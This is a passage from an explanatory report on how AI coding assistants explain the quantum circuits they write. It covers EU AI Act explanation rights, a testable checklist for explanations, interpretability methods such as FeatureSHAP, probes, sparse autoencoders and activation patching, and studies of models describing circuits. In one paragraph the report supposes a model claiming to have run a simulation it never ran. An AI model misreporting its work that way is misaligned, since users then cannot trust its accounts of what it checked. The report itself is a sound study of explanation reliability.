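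The NIST report's account of how people receive explanations is also dated. Phillips and colleagues distinguish fixed explanations, explanations that respond to a user's query, and two-way conversations in which the system can also ask questions. In 2021 they knew of no system that could hold such a conversation. Chat assistants now do so routinely, but being able to ask follow-up questions doesn't make the answers more accurate.

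### What European law requires

The right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act belongs to people affected by decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

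The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies only where no other EU law provides an equivalent right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the explanation rights in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, come first.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The companies must also document each system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for, and assess the technical measures that help users interpret its outputs (Annex IV, reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). These duties concern the system as a whole.

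Many of these rules don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers include delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements among their reasons for postponing that deadline. The rules that classify high-risk systems and set their makers' duties, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

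Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments didn't postpone it. But it depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Writing software isn't one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and policing, but a particular use of a coding assistant could still qualify. If a university used one to grade students' quantum circuits, for example, that would count as evaluating learning outcomes, which Annex III lists. A student could then ask for an explanation of a grade that did them serious harm, but would have no right to an explanation of a circuit the assistant had written.

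A system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The new recitals exclude systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience, and an ordinary coding assistant fits that description. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, so the treatment of borderline cases may still change.

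Some of the Act's duties do apply to ordinary assistants. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind coding assistants, has applied since August 2025. It calls for documentation of what a model can and can't do, chiefly for regulators and companies that build on it. Neither duty requires an explanation of an individual output, and the Act gives a developer in Europe no right to ask why the assistant put an X gate on q3.

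### Requirements that a user can test

In practice, then, users and their employers have to set their own requirements. The list below combines the needs that Sun and colleagues recorded, the NIST principles, and known failures of quantum code. No standards body has endorsed it. Each item comes with a test that doesn't require trusting the model.

1. The explanation states the target: what the circuit should do, in terms precise enough to test. Li and colleagues' definition of a correct program presupposes such a specification, and a workshop participant wanted a description to compare with the request. To test this item, give the statement to a programmer who hasn't seen the circuit. They should be able to write a test from it that a wrong circuit would fail.

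2. It states the bit order and gives the exact string that the program should print. This item guards against the reversed strings described earlier. The tester should choose a string that changes when reversed, because 101 would hide the mistake.

3. It names the library version and the machine it assumes, including the available gates and which qubits are neighbours. "System requirements" was one of the new categories in the workshops, and outdated library calls are a known failure. The tester installs the stated version on a clean machine and runs the program. For real hardware, they also compile the circuit for the named chip and count the two-qubit gates.

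4. It marks each claim about the circuit as proved, simulated, measured on hardware or unchecked, and says how to repeat the check. NIST's first principle calls for evidence or reasons but sets no standard for them, so this item is stricter. The tester repeats the check and then runs it on a deliberately broken circuit, for example one without `qc.x(3)`. A check that still passes can't support the claim. Counting results alone, for instance, can miss a wrong relative phase.

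5. It names at least one reasonable alternative and the cost of choosing it. Participants in the workshops asked for alternatives, and tests often leave several designs open. The tester builds the alternative and compares the numbers of qubits and gates. This can confirm the comparison, but not that the model considered the alternative before writing the code.

6. It says what the model doesn't know and where the circuit might fail. This follows from NIST's knowledge limits and from the questions about limitations in the workshops. The tester removes a necessary detail from the request, such as the target chip, and looks for a question or a stated assumption. They should also try a complete request, because a model that attaches the same warning to everything would pass the first half of the test.

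7. For choices that the user can't easily check, it names the part of the request that led to them. This is the only item about the model's reasons, and it corresponds to NIST's explanation accuracy. The tester can apply the counterfactual test described earlier, with the same limits.

Here is how a short explanation might meet these requirements. Suppose a user wants a Bernstein-Vazirani circuit for hidden string 011, with q0 first, and mentions that the real function will later arrive as a component that flips a helper qubit. The assistant could write:

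> This Qiskit 2 program should recover the string 011, with q0 first. Qiskit will print 110, because it puts q0 on the right. I ran it 1,000 times on a noiseless simulator and got 110 every time. I haven't tested other strings or run it on real hardware, and I don't know which chip you plan to use. Z gates on q1 and q2 would do the same with one fewer qubit, but I kept the helper qubit because your real function needs it.

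A programmer can check nearly all of this in a few minutes, except for the simulator run and the stated reason for keeping the helper. A model with no simulator could also write that it had run the circuit 1,000 times, and repeating the run could confirm the number but not that the model had run the circuit. It would be safer for the surrounding software to attach the simulator's log than to rely on the model's report. To check the stated reason, the user would have to delete the remark about the real function and ask again many times.

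Few people would want all seven items for every small circuit. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but less accessible to some readers, and that a simple one may suit them better. An assistant could leave out the alternatives and hardware details until someone asks. It should state the bit order and identify any claims it hasn't checked without being asked, because the users who most need this information are the least likely to ask for it.

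## How are explanations of generated code produced?

A user who wonders which part of a request led to a design choice can ask the model and get an answer in words. Researchers can also change the request many times and compare the resulting programs, or examine the numbers the network computes while it writes. These methods are slower and mostly produce scores, which are much less informative to a user than a paragraph of text but more closely tied to what the model did.

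The table lists the main techniques. "Hidden states" are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Connection to the model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The request and the code so far | Text inside the program | Can influence the code that follows it |
| Post-hoc explanation | The request and the finished code | Text after the program | None guaranteed |
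| Reasoning trace | The request | Text before the program | Can influence the whole program |
| Attribution | Many shortened versions of the request | A score for each part of the request | Measured changes in the output |
| Attention map | Weights from a single run | A score for each earlier token | Shows one ingredient of the computation |
| Probe | Hidden states and known answers | A prediction, such as "this code will fail" | Correlation |
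| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | A short list of active features | Correlation, unless researchers also change the features |
| Activation patching | Two runs on slightly different prompts | The places in the network that can change the output | Direct intervention |
| Shapley values over gates | A circuit | A score for each gate | None |

### Explanations in words

A model writes comments as part of the program, so a comment above a line is written before that line and can influence it. For example, writing `# put the helper in the minus state` probably makes the model more likely to write `qc.x(3)` next. A comment to the right of a line is written after that line's code, so it can influence only the lines below.

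Models respond to comments, even false ones. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, gave four models short Python functions in which a comment or a name contradicted the code, and asked what the functions would return. The models often gave the answer suggested by the misleading comment or name. The researchers wrote those comments, but a model's own comments also enter its context, so a false one could lead the model to write a wrong gate later in the code.

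A post-hoc explanation is written after the code, so it cannot influence the code. A model that explains its own code in the same conversation can draw on hidden states from when it wrote the code, but nothing in the process requires the explanation to be accurate. A model can also explain code that another model or a person wrote, and the explanation will look much the same.

A reasoning trace can shape all of the generated code, but only experiments can show how much it did. Ordinary software can also produce explanations. For example, a rule-based engine can list each transformation it makes to a circuit so that another program can check the steps.

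Explanations in words are popular with users, but software engineering research has paid them relatively little attention. In the studies Mohammadkhani and colleagues reviewed, researchers mostly explained older, simpler machine-learning models and seldom used natural language. Cao and colleagues found that about 34% of the papers they reviewed used a ready-made explanation toolkit, the most common of five approaches.

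### Dividing the credit among parts of a request

The counterfactual test described earlier can show whether deleting a phrase from the request changes the code, but the effect of one phrase can depend on the others. If a request mentions the hidden string twice, deleting only one mention may leave the code unchanged, even though deleting both would change it.

Shapley values are a standard answer to this problem. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To find one player's share, you add that player to every possible group of the others, note how much the payoff rises each time, and take a weighted average. Heese, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Quantum Circuits with Shapley Values*, give the formula for player i out of N:

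φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i. The function v gives the payoff of a group, and |S| is the number of players in it. The factorials weight every order in which the players could arrive equally.

For generated code, the players are parts of the request. The payoff is the similarity between the program that the model writes from a shortened request and the one it wrote from the full request, where 1 means identical. Suppose the request has two parts, "Bernstein-Vazirani" (A) and "secret 110" (B). These values are invented:

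- v(none) = 0
- v(A) = 0.4, because the model writes the right kind of circuit for some other string
- v(B) = 0.2, because only a few lines match
- v(A, B) = 1

With two players, both weights are ½, so the shares are:

φ_A = ½ (0.4 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.6

φ_B = ½ (0.2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.4) = 0.4

The shares add up to the full payoff of 1, which is one of the method's attractions. However, they don't show how much of the payoff depends on having both phrases, which a user might want to know. On their own, the phrases achieve 0.4 and 0.2. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. A second model with v(A) = 0.6 and v(B) = 0.4, where the two values simply add up to 1, would get the same shares, even though each phrase achieves more on its own than in the first model.

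### FeatureSHAP

Until recently, tools of this kind mostly scored individual tokens. One popular tool, SHAP, estimates Shapley values for the inputs of any model, and TokenSHAP adapts it to prompts, giving each word fragment its own score. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, object that developers don't reason one token at a time. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, released in December 2025, scores larger pieces of the prompt, such as a requirement or a function signature.

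FeatureSHAP has three components:

- The **splitter** divides the request into features. For requests in English, Vitale and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini, with instructions to copy the text exactly. The software then checks that the pieces add up to the original request.
- The **modifier** deletes features in different combinations and sends each shortened request to the model.
- The **comparator** measures how similar each new program is to the original one. It uses CodeBLEU, a score that combines overlapping words, the structure of the syntax and the flow of data between variables.

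FeatureSHAP then computes the Shapley values from these similarities. Splitting the request into larger pieces also reduces the computation. A request of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, but if the splitter groups the tokens into eight features, there are only 256. For longer requests, FeatureSHAP can sample some of the combinations. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works with closed commercial models. Vitale and colleagues contrast this with earlier tools such as CodeQ, which finds a minimal part of the input that accounts for a prediction but needs information from inside the model.

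Nobody knows the true influence of each phrase, so Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP's scores by adding phrases that should have no influence. They inserted a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, into requests from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. They kept only the requests for which the model's program stayed exactly the same, so the added sentence should score near zero. Across four models, its average score was between 0.010 and 0.029, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 for random scores.

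A harder version of the test took the irrelevant feature from a different BigCodeBench task, so it looked like a real instruction. This version also added a stronger competing method, in which GPT-5-mini read the request and the finished program and estimated how much each feature had contributed. The table shows the average score each method gave the irrelevant feature, so lower is better.

| Model that wrote the code | Requests kept | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini's estimate | Random |
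|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP did significantly better than GPT-5-mini on the three Qwen models, and there was no significant difference on GPT-4.1-nano. This is decent evidence that FeatureSHAP doesn't assign influence where there is none. But the test is easy, because Vitale and colleagues kept a request only if adding the extra feature left the program unchanged, and FeatureSHAP computes its scores from just this kind of change. They also accept that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient.

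GPT-5-mini's results are also a problem for the test, because its estimates were nearly as good even though it never ran the other models and had no information about how they worked. Vitale and colleagues suggest that it could spot the irrelevant feature because that feature didn't fit the surrounding text. A method can therefore do well on this test from the text alone, without measuring anything about the model that wrote the code. The test also doesn't show whether the high scores are accurate, which are the ones users will look at.

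Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people, nearly half of them PhD students. Participants rated how closely the highlighted parts matched the parts they considered most important, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. The researchers call this match faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the ratings measure plausibility. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the others.

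### What the scores leave out

A user can't tell from a score for "secret 110" which gates the phrase affected, or whether the model used it correctly. A model that reads the string backwards depends on it just as much as one that reads it correctly, so the phrase could get the same score either way.

FeatureSHAP also gives no score to anything that stays in place throughout the test. If it splits only the user's message, an example circuit in the assistant's standing instructions can't receive a score, however much the model copied from it. Tutorials in the training data can't receive one either. Removing parts of a short request also often leaves a strange prompt. For example, "secret 110" alone might produce no quantum code at all, so part of the score reflects how the model responds to fragments that no user would send.

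CodeBLEU has a particular problem as a comparator for quantum code. Bernstein-Vazirani programs that find the strings 110 and 011 can differ in just two digits, so CodeBLEU would probably rate them as very similar. The version with Z gates and no helper qubit finds the same string as the version with CNOTs, but the code looks less alike. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may miss equivalent behaviour. A comparator that ran both circuits and compared the printed strings would handle these two cases better, but it would still miss a wrong relative phase in a circuit that is supposed to prepare a particular state.

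### Attention maps

Looking inside the model should avoid some of these problems, since it does not require deleting anything. Attention weights are the easiest numbers to display. Language models contain many small components called attention heads. Each time the model processes a token, every head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An attention map colours the text by these weights.

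The map is easy to misread because a weight shows how much a head takes from a position, but not what information it takes. After the first few layers, the hidden state at "110" also contains information from the words before it, so "110" may be bright for reasons that have little to do with the string itself. Later layers may not use the information a head takes. Each layer also has many heads, and the display's designer has to choose some or average them all, which can produce quite different pictures.

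An attention map might highlight "Bernstein-Vazirani" when the model writes `qc.x(3)`. This would be consistent with a model that works out the phases, one that recalls a tutorial, or one in which the attention head shown in the map has no effect on the gate. To find out whether the head matters, a researcher has to switch it off and see if the gate changes.

### Probes

A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states. To build a simple probe for correct code, they feed the model many working and faulty programs and record its hidden states. They then subtract the average hidden state for the faulty programs from the average for the working ones, which gives a direction. The further a new program's hidden state lies along that direction, the more likely the program should be to work.

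In an earlier study by Ribeiro and others, a probe like this picked the correct program out of four candidates in 41% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Guessing would give 25%. The probe also did better than the models' own confidence. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) examined whether the probe was detecting correctness or some quirk of the set-up. They tried 576 configurations on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying how they calculated the direction, the wording of the prompt, the position of the hidden states and the data.

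The best way of calculating the direction was the same on both benchmarks, but the best prompt wording, position and model were not. The researchers also suspected that the probe might be picking up differences in style between working and faulty programs. To rule this out, they paired working programs with copies that differed only in a small bug, such as a plus changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a probe built from these pairs could tell the two versions apart very well, but this success didn't carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. The models' hidden states evidently contain something related to correctness, but it doesn't seem to work as a general-purpose error detector.

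Whether code will work can be predicted even before the model writes it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks and recorded its hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe used these states to predict whether the model's first attempt would work. Its AUC was 0.881, so a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 88% of the time. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco adjusted for length.

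This probe may largely reflect how hard the task is for the model. It can't have found a bug, because the model hadn't written any code yet. A similar probe for quantum code might learn that translating logic puzzles for Grover's algorithm usually goes badly, which would be a useful warning but wouldn't explain any particular mistake. Explaining a mistake requires finding the faulty part of the program. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes that examine the hidden states for each line of code to try to locate the faulty lines.

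Probes trained to predict physical facts could give more direct evidence about the reasons behind a circuit. If a probe could predict from the hidden states, just before the model writes the first CNOT, whether the helper qubit is in the plus or the minus state, this would be some evidence that the model tracks phases. The evidence would still be correlational, because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use to choose the next gate.

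### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers train it to find. Sparse autoencoders instead start from the hidden states and break them down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. This is useful because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as Python syntax and Korean text.

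*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The model solved 29.9% of a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems, each with a description and three tests. Tahimic and Cheng took the hidden states from the end of each prompt and searched all 26 layers for features that were more active before correct programs than before incorrect ones, or the reverse.

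One feature reportedly predicts errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that are flagged. About 70% of the model's programs were wrong, so flagging every program would also score about 0.82. The precision and recall figures imply that the feature flagged about 98% of programs, and its AUC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The F1 score rose to 0.986 at high temperature settings, where the model picks unlikely tokens more often, most likely because nearly every program then failed.

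Tahimic and Cheng also tested whether features affect the code, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They added a feature associated with correct code to the model's hidden states, a technique called steering. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs, including a letter-counting function that had returned zero for every letter, but it broke 14.66% of the working programs. At the model's usual success rate, steering would fix about 28 programs in every 1,000 and break about 44.

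One proposal is to steer only when the error detector signals an error, to protect the programs that already work. A detector that signals an error 98% of the time would protect very few of them.

In another experiment, Tahimic and Cheng edited the model's weights so that it could no longer use the feature. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had worked, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. They conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code. The edited model often wrote relevant comments but no working program, or nothing at all. The feature may therefore matter more for starting to write code than for writing it correctly, especially since it also makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely.

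The study also shows how attention weights can mislead. Steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng infer that success depends on attending to the tests rather than the description, and advise users to concentrate on test examples. But they measured attention at one layer and one token, during an intervention that broke more programs than it fixed. Comparing results from prompts without the tests and prompts without the descriptions would be a much better basis for this advice.

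Later work tries to follow a computation across several steps. For example, Abdelsalam and colleagues mention CodeCircuit, which traces how information flows through a model as it generates code and uses this to identify the lines that contribute to predictions about correctness.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is closer to a controlled experiment. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run a model on a "clean" prompt and save its internal values (activations). They then run it on a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different answer, but overwrite one activation with the saved value. If the answer switches to the clean one, that part of the network has a causal role. Researchers can also damage part of the clean run to see whether the clean answer depends on it.

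For a quantum circuit, a researcher might use two prompts that ask for a Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, one with the hidden string 110 and the other with 011, where q0's bit is written first. The two programs are identical up to the first `qc.cx(`, where the next token should be 0 for 110 and 1 for 011. The researcher runs the second prompt and replaces its hidden states with those from the first, one layer and one token at a time. If a replacement changes the output from 1 to 0, the copied hidden state carries information about the string that the model can use to place the gate.

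Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 sets of three short functions in ordinary Python. In each set, one version had a comment and code that agreed, another had a changed word in a comment or name (say, "even" to "odd"), and the third had changed code. They gave all versions the same number of tokens so that they could swap hidden states position by position. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

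When the models predicted a function's output, patching had the most effect at the changed word or code in the early layers. In the middle layers, it had an effect at a few other tokens, and in the late layers, at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. This suggests the models collect information about the conflict in a few places and then pass it to the position where they answer. When the models wrote tests, some of the relevant information was also in the part of the test they had already written.

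The experiment doesn't show how often models are misled by comments in practice, because the researchers chose functions that caused a conflict for at least one of the models. It also tested models on reading code, not on writing a program from a request.

Sources differ somewhat on how much patching can prove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to make "definitive causal claims". Abdelsalam and colleagues are more cautious, citing earlier work showing that the results can vary substantially with the method and the measure of success, and that patching is evidence of a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not a complete account of the model's algorithm. The cautious view seems right because, in the quantum example, a model that fills in a template from a tutorial would also have to get the string from the prompt to the CNOT. Patching could show that route without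 showing whether the model used any physics.

The earlier request in which the helper is already in the minus state would suit that question better. The researcher could patch between that request and the ordinary one to find out what, if anything, carries information about the helper's state to the place where the model writes or omits `qc.x(3)`.

### Has anyone looked inside a model that writes quantum circuits?

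There seems to be no published study that uses probes, sparse autoencoders or patching on a language model that writes quantum circuits. Any conclusions drawn from these methods about such a model are extrapolated from work on ordinary code, mostly Python.

Two recent papers are related, but neither looks inside a model that writes quantum code. Farias and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on existing circuits and asked it to list the gates that supported its interpretation, but they judged it by its answers and didn't examine the network. *Watching Quantum Models Think* (Iacopetta, 2026) looks inside a model by tracking entanglement and other quantum properties from layer to layer. But that model is a quantum circuit that Iacopetta trained on small artificial tasks, and it doesn't write programs.

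Part of the difficulty is that probes and patching require a model's hidden states, which companies don't usually make available for their best systems. The studies above that examined a model's internals mostly used open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whereas closed models such as GPT-6 Astra have the highest scores on quantum code. Outsiders could run FeatureSHAP on closed models, though Vitale and colleagues tested it only on ordinary Python. To study internals, researchers could sensibly start with an open model that has some skill at Qiskit and the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, which is small enough for them to work out in advance what information the model should represent.

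### Shapley values for gates

Heese and colleagues have already applied Shapley values to quantum circuits, treating the gates as the players. They remove gates in different combinations, run the remaining circuit and measure the effect on some property. The property could be how much entanglement the circuit can create, how closely a real quantum processor matches an ideal simulator, or how efficiently a compiler can fit the circuit to a particular chip.

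One of their experiments used a two-qubit circuit that helps sort data points into two classes. For each combination of gates, they retrained the classifier on 40 points and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. A gate's Shapley value is its share of that accuracy. The basic circuit has seven gates, which give 128 combinations. Repeating the pattern three times gives 21 gates and about two million combinations, so they sampled 1% of them. On real hardware, noise also changes the result from run to run, so the values become estimates. Calculating Shapley values takes so much computation that *A Quantum Algorithm for Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) proposes using a quantum computer to estimate them.

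Heese and colleagues say the scores explain why a circuit works well for a task. *Analysis of Parameterized Quantum Circuits* (2024) uses a similar approach to find which types of gate let a circuit reach a wider range of quantum states. In both cases the explanation is about the circuit. Although FeatureSHAP applies the same formula to a request, here the formula gives no information about the model, or even whether a model was involved.

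In the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit for the hidden string 011, let one player be `qc.x(3)` and the other be the two CNOTs together, and leave all the other gates in place. The payoff is the probability of finding the hidden string. The circuit prints 000 with neither player or with only one, so the payoff is 0. With both, the payoff is 1, and each player gets a share of 0.5. A user who asks why the X gate is there learns that the circuit needs both it and the CNOTs to find the string. The shares don't depend on how the model produced the code, so they would be the same if it had copied every line from a tutorial.

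## Are models' descriptions of quantum circuits correct?

A physicist could check each statement in a model's description of a circuit against the gates, but that takes an expert's time. Researchers more often ask models for answers that a program can check, such as the circuit's output or whether two circuits do the same thing.

### Ratings from four engineers

In *Exploring LLM-Driven Explanations for Quantum Algorithms* (2024), d'Aloisio, Fortunato and colleagues had people grade the explanations, in what they believed was the first study of how well language models explain quantum code. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and TinyLlama, all long since superseded, the OpenQASM code for seven well-known algorithms, including Grover's search and the quantum Fourier transform, and asked for a high-level explanation of each. Half of the requests also gave the algorithm's name and the number of qubits.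 They made each request three times, which produced 126 explanations.

Four software engineers who work in quantum computing rated each explanation from 1 (entirely wrong) to 5 (high quality), without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. The table shows the average ratings.

| Model | Code only | Code, name and qubit count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| Llama 2 | 2.02 | 3.54 |
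| TinyLlama | 1.36 | 2.38 |

The extra line in the prompt raised the scores considerably. For GPT-3.5, almost every explanation written with the name scored higher than almost every explanation written without it. When the models had only the code, the raters considered most explanations closer to wrong than right.

The ratings are a rough measure of correctness. A single score covered both truth and quality, so a shallow but true explanation could get the same 3 as a detailed one with a serious mistake. The raters' agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. D'Aloisio and colleagues take this as a reason to develop a more systematic method. One rater had less than a year of experience with quantum computing.

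The raters also had a one-line description of each algorithm beside the code. An explanation that starts from the right name will tend to agree with that description, whether or not the model analyzed the gates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from raters comparing the explanation with the description instead of tracing the circuit.

Asking again didn't improve the explanations. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used much the same wording on each attempt, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between attempts. Without the name, both models' explanations were consistently poor, so a user who got the same explanation three times would have had no reason to trust it more.

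### When the model already knows the name

When a model explains a circuit it wrote, the user has usually just asked for the algorithm by name. The model may then describe the textbook algorithm instead of the circuit. This is harmless if the circuit is right, but it hides the mistake if the circuit is wrong.

The table compares a standard account of the Bernstein-Vazirani algorithm with two versions of the earlier circuit for the hidden string 011, one with the line `qc.x(3)` and one without it.

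| Statement in the explanation | Working circuit | Without `qc.x(3)` |
|---|---|---|
| The helper qubit is in the minus state. | True | False, it is in the plus state |
| Each CNOT puts a sign on its control. | True | False, the CNOTs change nothing |
| The last H gates turn q1 and q2 into 1. | True | False, both become 0 |
| Qiskit prints 110. | True | False, it prints 000 |
| The circuit queries the function once. | True | True |

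A reader who knows the algorithm would find nothing wrong with this explanation unless they also looked for the missing line.

The ratings suggest that models follow a circuit's label rather than its gates, but d'Aloisio and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they never gave a model a wrong name, for example by labelling Grover's code as a Fourier transform. A more realistic test than mislabelling working code would give a broken circuit its intended name and count the statements in the model's description that are true only of the working version.

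Other research gives some reason for concern. In the experiments by Abdelsalam and colleagues described earlier, a misleading comment or name could change a model's answer about ordinary Python code. GroverGPT+, a specialised model, raises a similar problem with labels. It reads a circuit for Grover's algorithm, writes a reasoning trace identifying the oracle and the answer it marks, and predicts the output. It was almost always right on circuits like those in its training data, which had two to nine qubits.

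Ip, Myers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* that the study's circuit files labelled both the oracle and the diffuser, the part that makes the marked answer more likely to appear. A model could therefore find the answer in the oracle block and ignore the rest. The model's traces discussed only the oracle, so its explanation would presumably stay the same if the diffuser contained a wrong gate.

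Models also go along with false statements about quantum computing in general. *Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) includes 350 questions that rest on a false premise. One is based on the claim that Shor's algorithm speeds up all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems, and asks which optimisation technique works best with it. The model should reject this premise, because Shor's algorithm factors integers and solves a few related problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on these questions, 65.7%, but it scored 79.7% on another 350 questions that asked for an explanation and had no false premise.

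These questions concern concepts, so nothing in the prompt contradicts the premise. A model given code with a wrong label can at least compare the two. Newer models may also do better than the ones Afane and colleagues tested.

### Forty-five circuits without names

Farias and colleagues did the opposite, removing every clue to the algorithm except the gates. Besides the Bernstein-Vazirani circuits described earlier, they tested GPT-6 Astra on Grover's algorithm and the quantum Fourier transform. They made five circuits for each algorithm, again with standard gates, with a restricted set of gates and in disguise.

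To disguise a circuit, they cut it into groups of four operations. After each group they inserted a random gate on every qubit, and before the next group they inserted its inverse. In symbols, a group Gᵢ becomes

CᵢGᵢCᵢ₋₁†

where Cᵢ stands for the gates inserted after group i and the dagger marks an inverse. Multiplying the groups in order puts each insertion next to its inverse, and the two cancel. They then rewrote each group in the restricted set of gates, which left a circuit that does exactly the same thing through an unfamiliar series of rotations.

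Astra had to describe what the circuit does, guess its purpose, predict the result, cite gates as evidence, suggest other possible purposes and state its confidence. It could not run any code.

| Algorithm | Named, standard | Named, restricted | Named, disguised | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| Fourier transform | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not marked |
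| Bernstein-Vazirani | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 15 |

Astra named the algorithm for all 15 standard circuits, 11 of the 15 restricted ones and 12 of the 15 disguised ones. It predicted the most likely output correctly in 29 of 30 cases. Farias and colleagues left the Fourier transform out of this count because a single output string gives little information about what that circuit does.

They also print in full two of Astra's answers about the same Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, which has four data qubits and a hidden string whose only 1 is at q2. For the standard version, Astra correctly explained how phase kickback turns q2 into 1 and why the other data qubits return to 0. It also predicted the right string, 0100, and gave the bit order.

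Astra's confidence in the name was only 0.85, because the circuit would also suit the Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm, which tests whether a function is constant or returns 0 and 1 equally often. This caution was reasonable, since the gates are the same in both cases and don't show which algorithm the programmer had in mind.

In the disguised version, the only two-qubit gate is RXX(π/2), which rotates two qubits jointly. Astra worked out that the helper is in the minus state when this gate acts. Since X multiplies the minus state by −1, the joint rotation reduces to a rotation of q2 alone by −π/2 about the X axis. Later rotations cancel it, so q2 stays at 1. Astra again predicted 0100, but it called the purpose "not identifiable" and gave a confidence of 0.1.

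The reasoning about RXX is correct, and it isn't the usual textbook account of Bernstein-Vazirani. But a student who read it would learn only that some redundant rotations leave one qubit at 1, not what the circuit is for. A model that relies on the algorithm's name can easily make the opposite mistake and explain the circuit's purpose without explaining what its gates do.

This is the best evidence so far that a current model can describe a circuit correctly from its gates alone, but it has several limits:

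- There were only five circuits for each algorithm.
- Farias and colleagues marked the names and the output strings. They did not systematically assess what Astra wrote about phase and interference, which is where an explanation is most likely to go wrong.
- Naming the Fourier transform doesn't show that Astra described it correctly, and measured frequencies wouldn't reveal a mistake about relative phases.
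- The rewritten circuits were also longer and deeper, so length may account for some of the missed names.

Bernstein-Vazirani is also a relatively easy test. Its data qubits never become entangled with each other or with the helper qubit, so a model can follow them one at a time without tracking all 16 amplitudes. Grover's algorithm does entangle its qubits, and Astra still got 14 of the 15 Grover outputs right, though the circuits had only three search qubits.

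### When Astra explained its own proposals

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary use because Astra explained its own output. As in the ansatz experiment described earlier, Astra had to choose angles that would minimise an energy, but these 90 problems had known solutions that the circuit template could reach. With each set of angles, Astra explained why they should work, typically in a little over 40 words.

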